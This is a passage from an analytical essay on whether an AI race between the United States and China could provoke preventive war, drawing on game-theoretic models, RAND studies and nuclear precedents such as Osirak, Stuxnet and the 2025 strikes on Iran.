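A private assurance from Washington would prove very little, because an American government that planned to use its lead against China would give the same assurance as one that didn't. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Patell and Guest think diplomacy can help, since years of regular contact provide some evidence about a government's aims and let the United States find out whether anyone believes its assurances. But they expect diplomacy to work only alongside stronger measures.

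The strongest objection to restraint applies even if the promise is sincere. The United States now has to consider allies, trading partners and enemies who can hurt it. If it could defeat all of them at little risk, its past behaviour might be a poor guide to what it would do next. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It is closely related to the commitment problem central to the case for preventive attack.

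Intentions can also change, which the paper calls the type shift problem. Presidents leave office, and one who stays may come to want dominance once it becomes possible. Suppose Beijing thinks each American president has a 15 per cent chance of being willing to dominate it. If the American advantage would last for only one presidency, the danger stays below the 20 per cent level at which Beijing would attack in the example. If the advantage would last for two, the chance that at least one president is willing rises to about 28 per cent, and Beijing would attack even though it thought both presidents would probably be harmless.

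### What a costly signal has to do

States try to make their promises believable by attaching costs to them. *Demonstrating Restraint* borrows four kinds of costly signal from international relations. A state can bear a cost now regardless of what it does later (a sunk cost), bear one later regardless of what it does (an installment cost), accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise (tying its hands), or bear a cost now that it recovers if it keeps its promise (a reducible cost).

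Sunk costs can show that a state is serious about a threat, but they are bad at showing restraint. Suppose a Chinese preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept sunk costs of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of dominance. The aggressive government would accept any sunk costs that the restrained one would, so China cannot use them to distinguish the two. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

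A penalty that applies only to trampling can work. If it is at least 100, even an aggressive government has nothing to gain by using its advantage. China might still not know which kind of government it faced, but it wouldn't need to. A government that would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could never use might refuse to accept the penalty, and its refusal would show China which kind it was.

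However, the penalty has to be very large and stay large after AI has changed the world. Forfeiting a trillion dollars might deter a president today but seem trivial once AI had made the country many times richer.

### Which AI measures would cost anything

Many of the measures the United States could take soon would require little sacrifice. For instance, it could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want an AI to behave. But training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and the government could later have the text removed. A law requiring a public process for changes would help a little, because removing the text would then alert other countries and embarrass the government.

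The table shows some measures that would cost more.

| Measure | What the United States would lose by trampling a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge to respect sovereignty | Its reputation | A dominant state may not need one |
| Law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Support at home | Voters may not mind a successful attack |
| AI chips kept in a country it doesn't control | The chips | It might take them back by force |
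| Automatic shutdown of key assets after a first strike | The assets | A false alarm could trigger it |
| Weapons that fire only in reply to an attack | Nothing, but it couldn't use them to strike first | It may have other weapons |

The law would need careful wording. The War Powers Consultation Act, a bill introduced in 2014, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons lasting an afternoon might have met neither condition.

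Keeping chips abroad is the most practical of the stronger ideas, because American companies could still use the chips remotely while the host country held them as security against an American attack. To avoid losing them, the United States would have to seize the chips at the same moment as it attacked its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. But if the chips had already helped to design the decisive weapons, losing them might no longer matter much. The automatic shutdown has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

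Patell and Guest also consider building AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or refuse to help with trampling. A rival would have to verify that the systems it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless system might contribute to scientific research that later led to a decisive weapon.

Some signals could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for secret weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the strongest measures today. Weaker measures might reassure a government that is undecided about acting aggressively and unsure about American plans, but they would do little to reassure one already convinced that it faces destruction.

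In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND suggests a more limited promise, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. This wouldn't cover how the winner would behave, but each side could see sooner whether the other was keeping its word. Mazarr doesn't think promises are enough either, because the two governments trust each other too little. He thinks it matters more to make each country hard to overwhelm.

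### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop this idea for the United States. Their strategy is mainly to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as adversaries build them. They want to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep American options open afterwards. They are not trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

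A resilient country can recognise that it is behind without concluding that it has to act immediately. For example, a Chinese AI might be able to find flaws in the control systems of American power stations a year before any American AI could find and fix them. If the grid had manual controls and spare transformers, and the military had its own power supply, a cyberattack might black out several cities for a few days. Without these safeguards, it might leave the country without power for months, and a president who learned of the Chinese AI in time might feel forced to strike first.

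The proposal draws on the Cold War. Mazarr, who makes a similar one, argues that peace then depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so that neither could gain by striking first. He would spread out, hide and harden AI facilities, improve cybersecurity, and train people to keep essential services running under attack.

Riding out a lead makes sense only if the lead is temporary or if its effects arrive slowly enough for the other side to adapt. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post reviewing the Rideout paper, the paper's main assumptions are that the benefits of AGI may spread gradually, organisations may be slow to use it, and countries close behind may catch up. The post is a weak source and praises the paper's diagnosis, but some of its criticisms deserve an answer.

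The main criticism of relying on resilience is that AI might improve itself so quickly that resilience would only postpone defeat. That would be a serious problem for a country whose safety depended on keeping up with its rival, but a nuclear power has less to fear as long as its deterrent survives.

The post also argues that the paper contradicts itself. As the post summarizes it, the paper casts doubt on whether states can tell when a rival is approaching AGI, but proposes a National Intelligence Center for AI that would spot dangerous military uses in time. These are different tasks, since flight tests of a new missile are easier to observe than progress inside a laboratory. The criticism is stronger for cyberweapons, which may leave no visible trace until someone uses them.

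A third criticism is that Beijing might see American resilience as preparation for war. Mueller answers in his earlier chapter that most measures to protect an AI industry add little offensive power. This is true of backup generators and scattered data centres, but a nationwide missile shield would also make an American first strike safer. Whether a rideout strategy alarms China therefore depends on which defences the United States chooses.

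The post also questions the paper's claim that the strategy would be relatively cheap. Mueller's own chapter partly supports this doubt. He writes that a country has to pay for most defences in advance, that they may slow its AI companies, and that protecting some targets may achieve little if the attacker can choose others. Private companies might also resist paying for resilience they don't think they need.

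### Changing the fear or changing the loss

Restraint and resilience affect different parts of the decision to attack. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders saw a 24 per cent chance of being trampled. They would have lost 100 if that happened and 20 if they went to war.

| Situation | Chance of being trampled | Harm if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 per cent | 100 | 24 |
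| Restraint by the United States | 18 per cent | 100 | 18 |
| Resilience in China | 24 per cent | 80 | 19.2 |
| Both | 18 per cent | 80 | 14.4 |

Either change makes the expected loss smaller than the loss from a war. But restraint works only if China believes the United States, while China can make itself more resilient without trusting anyone. If China could survive a broken American promise, it would also need less proof that the promise was sincere.

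Frelinger and Mueller wrote their strategy for the United States, which most versions of the recognition argument expect to be ahead. American resilience could stop Washington from panicking if China took the lead, and it would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but it would not make China safer from the United States. For that, China would need its own rideout strategy, probably with better-protected nuclear forces and command systems. American officials usually treat such improvements as a threat, but they may have to tolerate some of them if they want China to stay calm.

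Greater resilience can make the leading state's promises of restraint less reassuring. If American data centres are easy to damage, China knows that it could respond to a broken promise by attacking them. Hardening the data centres takes that option away. MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors for deterrence by threats of sabotage, relies on data centres being vulnerable in this way. Mueller writes that a country cannot maximise both protection and reassuring vulnerability, and that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. He recommends starting with measures that don't force this choice, such as better ways to identify who carried out a covert attack.

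Both approaches also have to start early. Resilience takes years to build, and a leader that promised restraint only once it was pulling ahead would be hard to believe, because a leader that planned to dominate its rival would also want to make that promise, to delay its rival's response.

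## Preventive attack: why a state might strike before it falls behind

The fourth premise of the recognition argument is that a state that is behind would rather attack than wait. A government can be certain that a rival is pulling ahead, expect the rival to abuse its lead, and still decide not to attack, because war would kill its own people and might fail. A preference for attacking needs explaining, because two governments that both expect a ruinous war would usually do better to agree on terms.

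### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would normally prefer some division of the stakes to fighting. In his classic paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that rational states may still fight because each hides its real strength or resolve from the other, or because one of them would later have good reason to break a deal.

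Secret AI programmes make it easy to misjudge a rival's strength. But even two governments with perfect information could end up at war because of the commitment problem. The deal that Aschenbrenner wants Washington to offer Beijing has this problem. Both countries might prefer it to a war, but Beijing would know that nobody could enforce it once American AI could disarm China, so the offer would be worth little to Beijing today, even if the president making it was sincere.

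AI might one day provide better lie detectors, which could show that a president meant what he said but not what he or his successor would want later.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that bargaining breaks down in this way when power shifts greatly in a short time. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Jack Levy expects the strength of the motive to depend on leaders' perceptions, including how fast they think their state is declining, how far behind it will end up, and how likely a later war is.

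### How sure a government must be

A simple model shows how strongly a government would have to believe in the danger before it attacked. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so holding the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war would permanently settle who holds it. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, and fighting would reduce its payoff by *c*, so attacking now is worth 5 − *c*.

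If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole of this year's prize, or 1. Next year the balance of power may shift. Both sides think this will happen with probability *b*. After the shift, the declining state would have only a 5 per cent chance of winning, so a war would be worth 0.5 − *c*. If that is negative, the state would rather accept nothing. If the shift doesn't come, a war is still worth 5 − *c*, and a rival that bargains hard will offer exactly that. Peace is therefore worth at most

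1 + 0.9 × [*b* × max(0, 0.5 − *c*) + (1 − *b*) × (5 − *c*)].

If *c* is 2, attacking is worth 3. Peace is worth 3.7 if the shift is impossible and 1 if it is certain. The two options are worth the same when the chance of the shift is about 26 per cent.

| Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Attack pays if belief in the shift exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17 per cent |
| 2 | 3 | 26 per cent |
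| 3 | 2 | 44 per cent |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 63 per cent |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | Never |

The claim that recognition triggers an attack then means that new evidence moves a government's belief from below this threshold to above it. A warning that raised the belief from 5 to 30 per cent, as in the earlier example of an intelligence service, would trigger an attack if the cost of war were 2, but not if it were 3. If the cost were 4, no amount of evidence would be enough.

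The commitment problem also arises in this example. With *c* at 2 and the shift certain, the rising state could offer 0.4 a year for ever, worth 4 in total, which the declining state would prefer to the 3 it expects from a war. The rising state would keep 6, more than the 5 it could expect even from a costless war. But after the shift, it would have no reason to keep giving up 0.4 a year.

### What nuclear retaliation changes

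Nuclear weapons make *c* larger. Suppose a conventional war would cause losses of 2, and nuclear retaliation would add losses of 100, ten times the value of the prize. A 2 per cent chance of retaliation then raises the expected losses of an attack from 2 to 4, and attacking is no longer worthwhile, however sure the government is of the shift.

However, this result assumes that the worst a state risks by waiting is losing the prize. If leaders expect the rival to destroy their state, they may risk much more. In the earlier example from *Demonstrating Restraint*, a state would lose 100 if trampled and 20 if it went to war, so attacking was the better choice once the chance of being trampled exceeded 20 per cent. The threat of nuclear retaliation therefore removes the incentive to attack only if leaders think falling behind would be better than the war they would risk to avoid it.

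A nuclear force that survived the shift would also reduce what the declining state stood to lose. If its chance of winning fell only from 50 to 40 per cent, the state would need to be 78 per cent confident, rather than 26 per cent, to attack at a cost of 2. If its chance fell only to 45 per cent, an attack would never be worthwhile.

This is why the dispute over the lead threshold matters here. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI leaves nuclear deterrence in place, so the shift in power between the United States and China is small and attacking to stop it would do enormous harm. He concludes that the danger of a rival getting wonder weapons first isn't likely enough to justify pre-emptive attacks. A government that disagreed with him about submarines and missile defence could accept his reasoning about war and still conclude that an attack was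 justified.

### A fast shift and a slow one

The speed of decline matters even if the state ends up equally weak. Suppose its chance of winning falls from 50 to 5 per cent in nine yearly steps of five points each, and war still reduces its payoff by 2. In the first year, attacking is worth 3. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5, or 3.25, because the rising state can offer it as much as that year's whole prize, worth 1, which more than makes up for one year's decline. The same is true in every later year, so the state never has a reason to attack, although it eventually loses almost everything.

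*The Manhattan Trap* suggests the opposite. Katzke and Futerman think a gradual lead is unlikely to become decisive, partly because the losing states would see the result well in advance and could intervene or steal the technology. The two arguments differ over whether the rising state would make concessions. If the United States spent nine years pulling ahead and offered China nothing, China might attack in one of the early years, but it might never find a good moment to attack if it were offered access to chips, medicines and cheap software each year.

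An intelligence explosion would leave no time for yearly concessions. A lead that became decisive over one summer would be much closer to the single drop from 50 to 5 per cent.

### What the model leaves out

The thresholds depend on who gains from avoiding a war. The model assumes that the rising state offers just enough to avoid one. If the declining state could instead expect to get 5 whenever the shift did not come, it would need to be about 56 per cent sure that the shift was coming, rather than 26 per cent, before attacking at a cost of 2.

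The model also assumes that the government must decide before it learns more. If it could wait a year, find out whether the shift was coming and still strike in time, waiting would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, and attacking now only 3, so it would always wait. A government is therefore most likely to attack when it thinks its last chance to act is about to pass, even if its evidence is no better than it was a month before.

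A real attack would also rarely settle the matter for good. Bombing a data centre might delay a programme by a year, after which the rival would be angrier and would hide its chips better. Sabotage might not achieve even that. The model also doesn't let the declining state speed up its own programme, or the rising state slow down to avoid a war. And it assumes that both states agree on how likely the shift is. If Chinese leaders thought it was 60 per cent likely and American leaders thought 5 per cent, Washington might offer far too little without realising that it was risking war.

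### The RAND estimate of the risk

Burdette and Demelash at RAND have examined the AGI case most directly. In *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2025) quotes their four main variables: what leaders expect the shift in power to look like, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. All four can be seen as parts of the small model. The expected shift sets the fall from 50 to 5 per cent, and the cost is *c*. A leader who thinks conflict is inevitable expects to lose more by waiting, and one who thinks an attack would fail expects to gain less by fighting.

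Applying these variables to AGI, they find that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. A leader who believed only some of this would have a weaker motive. For example, if AGI made a rival rich but left it vulnerable to retaliation, the lagging state would lose markets and influence but keep its independence. If the rival's lead would disappear within a year, the lagging state could wait. Participants in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe wanted the US government to be able to tell quickly whether an advantage would last.

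After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A reworded abstract, under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison about preventive "attacks" instead of preventive "war". The word "attacks" also covers smaller operations that might not start a war.

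Their estimate is a judgement based on theory and scenarios, since nobody has observed a state on the verge of an AGI monopoly. It counts against the strong form of the recognition argument, in which a rival's approaching lead makes war likely. But even a low probability of war between nuclear powers could be alarming. A 2 per cent chance each year would amount to about an 18 per cent chance over ten years.

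Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the study shows that people who work on AI policy face a dilemma. If they teach leaders how powerful AI may become, they may make an attack more likely. If they keep quiet, leaders will face the change unprepared. Clark considers the question open, even though most people would immediately choose to inform leaders. The dilemma looks less severe if leaders learn about more than the power of AI. A briefing that raised a president's estimate of the chance of a Chinese breakthrough from 10 to 40 per cent could make him want to strike. If it also explained why Chinese missiles would survive and how long the Americans would need to catch up, the briefing could lead him to expect more harm from war and less from waiting.

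### A leader that fears being caught

In the same small model, a state with a monopoly on AGI has a stronger reason to attack than the state behind, even though it has the least to fear. This fits Burdette and Demelash's comparison. Suppose the leader would have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war now, and a 50 per cent chance once its rival caught up. At a cost of 2, it should attack if it thinks the rival has more than about a 6 per cent chance of catching up. At a cost of 4, that threshold rises only to 11 per cent. Once the cost reaches 8.5, attacking is not worthwhile however likely the rival is to catch up.

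The leader is quicker to attack because it could gain little more through peace than by force, and it would lose almost half the prize if a rival caught up. The leader would also probably have better weapons and cyber tools, and it would know from its own experience what AGI could do, while a state without AGI would have to guess.

Nuclear weapons also deter the leader, though less strongly. If an ordinary war does a state 2 units of harm and retaliation would add 100, the leader would stop wanting to attack once the chance of retaliation reached 6.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the state behind. These figures overstate the leader's incentive to attack, because a state whose rival could still destroy its cities would not have a 95 per cent chance of winning anything worth having.

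A leader strong enough to win so easily might not need to fight, because it could threaten the rival into giving up its programme. An ultimatum would still count as crisis behaviour, and it might fail if the rival thought the leader was bluffing. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep the first nuclear monopoly, which is mildly reassuring.

The two kinds of attacker need different reassurances. The trailing state wants the leader to promise not to use its advantage. The leader would want the trailing state to promise never to catch up, or to stay friendly if it did, and would find that promise just as hard to keep believing. Measures that reassure one state can alarm the other. If China built a second, hidden set of data centres to survive an American lead, it would have less reason to panic, but the United States would have more reason to think its monopoly was ending.

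The leading state might also strike because it expects its rival to attack first. Such a pre-emptive attack could happen even if neither government had wanted a war. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, notes that a state can defend its AI programme by destroying the weapons that threaten it, but that doing so could trigger a major war between the United States and China. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to calmly plan a nuclear first strike merely because AGI has improved its chances of success. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

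### Attacks that fall short of war

A government that decides to act would have options between waiting and full-scale war. Mueller published a typology of possible responses in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* in July 2025. His later chapter describes possible targets and methods for a preventive attack. An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres or power lines; corrupt the models; or frighten, bribe or kill the people who build and finance them. It could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats or propaganda.

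He focuses mainly on how extreme an attack is and how easily the victim could identify the attacker. A missile strike on American data centres would be extreme and impossible to disguise. A flaw that hackers inserted into a training run might look like an ordinary engineering mistake. The threat of retaliation deters the missile strike much better than the hack, because the hackers' government may expect to escape blame. But an attack small enough to conceal may not achieve much.

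An attack that costs little can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. In the model with a war cost of 2, preventing a shift that is certain to come would be worth 2.7 to the declining state. A cyberattack with only a 5 per cent chance of preventing the shift would be worth trying if it cost less than 0.135, about a fifteenth of the cost of the war. Mueller makes the general point that even a tiny chance of success may be reason enough to try an attack that costs almost nothing.

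The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for covert sabotage than for war. Governments might sabotage a rival's programme even if they were very unsure how close it was to a decisive lead. Sabotage could still lead to war if the victim discovered it. Threats of equal retaliation might not deter sabotage. Mueller writes that a state losing the race might gladly let its own weaker AI industry suffer if it could cripple the leader's.

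Uncertainty can make a government more or less willing to act, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a reposted abstract that appears to be of Mueller's July paper. Leaders who can't rule out a catastrophe may feel great pressure to act, but they may also hesitate to take large risks when they don't know how big or how near the danger is. Judging by the model, a leader who can safely wait for better evidence should do so, while one who fears both destruction and losing the chance to act may attack even with a fairly low level of belief in the threat. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss would feel similarly.

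### The trap in racing for a decisive lead

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use the logic of preventive attack to argue against those who want the United States to race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept two of their opponents' assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China has to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and act before the project is finished, since by assumption nothing China did afterwards would work.

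They think China might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the American response would also be limited. They don't expect it to begin an all-out nuclear war, which would be as bad for it as losing the race. In their view, non-nuclear options make an attack more likely, because China may expect a milder reply.

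The United States can't keep its lead if Chinese spies can steal the research. But stopping them would take away China's peaceful way of keeping up and give it more reason to use force. Gathering the whole project at a few guarded sites to protect its secrets would also make the project easier to bomb.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and argue that all three are flawed.

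- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The United States might hide how far it had got. But it would have to hide its power use, its buildings, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers, and Delaney doubts that its laboratories could keep Chinese spies out.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to keep racing instead of attacking. But the race would then have to be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

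The last of these is a direct problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs a long American lead to make time for safety work.

### Whether the trap refutes racing

Anyone who counts a decisive advantage among the benefits of racing must also take it into account when counting the risks. But at some levels of confidence in that advantage, racing makes sense as insurance and attacking doesn't. A government might pay for a large AI programme because it thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that superintelligence will be decisive, just as Roosevelt paid for a bomb he doubted would work. In the small model, a rival with the same belief would not start a war if its losses from fighting were 2 or more.

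Even above that range, the threat of attack may make racing riskier without stopping it. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would build it. If racing also carried a risk of preventive war, just as bad and independent of the risk of losing control, racing would remain the better choice until the chance of war exceeded about 11 per cent. If the chance of a Chinese superintelligence were 30 per cent when America held back, that threshold would rise to 22 per cent.

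Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that states should hold back together. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than about one in nine, so even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement work.

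RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. According to a RAND newsletter, each country could push ahead as fast as possible for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge.

The chance of a preventive attack could turn one game into the other. Suppose a state that races alone gets 12 if it wins and 0 if it is attacked first. If nobody ever attacked, each state would want to race while the other held back, because 12 is more than the 10 it would get if both held back. If the chance of an attack were above about 17 per cent, the lone racer could expect less than 10 and would rather hold back as well.

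If Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely, the chance of war may be too small to have this effect. Katzke and Futerman would then have to rely more on the other dangers they describe: a state might lose control of its superintelligence, or whoever controlled it might use it to take power at home.

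## What states have done: nuclear precedents and AI policy to 2026

Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival before it gained an atomic bomb. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann that runs to about 2012, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had started for other reasons. For example, Allied forces raided a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Fuhrmann describes only two of the attacks, both by Israel, as raids out of the blue.

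### Governments that held back

In the late 1940s, American officials knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb but disagreed about when it would have one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said it might take up to twenty years. The scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned the government in 1944 to expect one in three or four years. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and American officials found out days later, when an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific.

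Groves argued in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The Truman administration never adopted the idea. In 1948 the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, but it had about fifty of them, did not know where all the Soviet plants were, and expected the Soviet army to march into Western Europe if war came. A military review in 1949 concluded that even an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

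The United States had much better warning of China's first nuclear test. By 1964 satellites had photographed the test site, although in August officials estimated that the test would come after the end of the year. It came in October. President Kennedy had considered several ways to stop the Chinese programme, including, according to Fuhrmann, tactical nuclear strikes on Chinese plants and the use of Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy also had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about action against the programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation.

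The likely toll of a war in Asia was one reason. Another was that State Department officials had studied the likely effects of a Chinese bomb and concluded that it would change little, since American forces would remain overwhelmingly stronger. In terms of the recognition argument, Washington saw the weapon coming but stopped believing it was a mortal threat.

By 1969 China had tested an atomic and a hydrogen bomb, though it had few ways of delivering them. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The American gave him no encouragement. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert, but the two governments had already agreed to talk about the border.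 Historians still disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. The crisis is the closest precedent for the AI case because both states had nuclear weapons, but China's arsenal was tiny then, and it now has hundreds of warheads.

In the North Korean crisis of 1994, the United States came closer to attacking. American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs, and in May the North Koreans began unloading a reactor whose spent fuel held enough plutonium for several more. Defense Secretary William Perry had a plan to bomb the site at Yongbyon, and later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its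 first three months. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June. In October the two governments signed a deal that froze the reactor, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

India came even closer to attacking Pakistan. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but her government called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation. He thinks a strike would quite possibly have led to war.

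### Governments that attacked

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and international inspectors had access to it, so Israel could be sure that it existed but not how Iraq would use it. The heads of Mossad and of military intelligence opposed the raid. Prime Minister Menachem Begin ordered it because he believed that Saddam Hussein would build three to five bombs and use them to cause another Holocaust. Iraq was already fighting Iran and had little capacity to fight a second war.

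After the raid destroyed the reactor, Iraq secretly began a more determined nuclear weapons programme, which was close to producing a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991.

In 2007 Israel found a reactor that Syria was building in the desert with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant to extract the plutonium. Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, but he declined. He thought the air force could easily destroy it but expected "severe blowback" if he bombed a sovereign country without warning. Israel bombed the reactor itself in September. It said nothing in public, which allowed Syria's president to pretend that nothing important had happened, and Syria did not retaliate.

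The next target was Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. The attack started no war and killed no one on the attackers' side, but it delayed Iran only briefly. Iran replaced the machines within months and went on to enrich more uranium than before.

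Israel openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. There was firm evidence of Iran's capability but much weaker evidence of its intentions. International inspectors knew that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Israel claimed that Iran was moving towards a bomb, but the US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah the year before, so Iranian retaliation looked less dangerous than it once had. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, a few at an American base in Qatar.

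Inspectors then lost track of the enriched uranium, and a larger war followed in 2026. In November, Donald Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What the target could do in return

| Case | What the worried government knew | Retaliation it had to expect | Attack? |
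|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Little about dates or sites | Invasion of Western Europe | No |
| China, 1963–64 | The test site and rough timing | A wider war in Asia | No |
| China, 1969 | That it already had bombs | A long land war, possibly a nuclear strike | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | The reactor, not its purpose | Little | Yes |
| North Korea, 1994 | The plutonium, perhaps one or two bombs | Shelling of Seoul and a major war | No |
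| Syria, 2007 | The reactor, not the rest of a programme | Missiles from a much weaker state | Yes |
| Iran, to 2010 | The enrichment plant | Little while the attack stayed secret | Yes, by computer |
| Iran, 2025 | The uranium, not a decision to build a bomb | Missile attacks | Yes |

How certain a state was about a rival's nuclear programme does not explain whether it attacked. Johnson's advisers knew more about the Chinese bomb than Begin knew about Iraq's plans, yet Israel attacked and the United States did not. The number of targets was not decisive either. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would stop the programme. But most of North Korea's programme was also at one site and was not attacked, while Iran was attacked in 2025 even though it had several sites.

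The target's ability to retaliate fits the outcomes better. In the cases of restraint, the target could have caused a huge war, while the states that were attacked were weaker than the attacker or could not be sure who had attacked them. China in 1964 fits less well, because it could not reach the United States and the Americans also doubted that its bomb mattered much.

Half the cases in the table ended in an attack, but that share is a poor guide to how often states use force when they recognise a rival's progress. The table includes only cases in which somebody seriously considered attacking or, as with the early Soviet programme, had an obvious motive to. It leaves out countries such as Britain and France, which built nuclear weapons without anyone planning to bomb them.

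### What the statistical studies found

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tried to get round this problem statistically. (Kreps is the political scientist who argues for more openness between AI rivals.) The two compiled every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, then tested which conditions made such cases more likely. A state counted as having seriously considered an attack if, for instance, a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one that never happened, or asked another country to help with one.

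Attacks on nuclear programmes were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or their foreign policy interests diverged widely. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attacks. In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm to themselves if they think a rival's bomb would seriously threaten their security.

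This seems to contradict the table and even Fuhrmann's own survey, which says the United States did not attack China or North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe. Part of the explanation may be that retaliation matters mostly in the final decision whether to strike. Perry was willing to plan a strike on North Korea despite the expected casualties, so the case counts as serious consideration. The expected casualties could still have stopped the strike, but a measure of willingness would not capture that effect.

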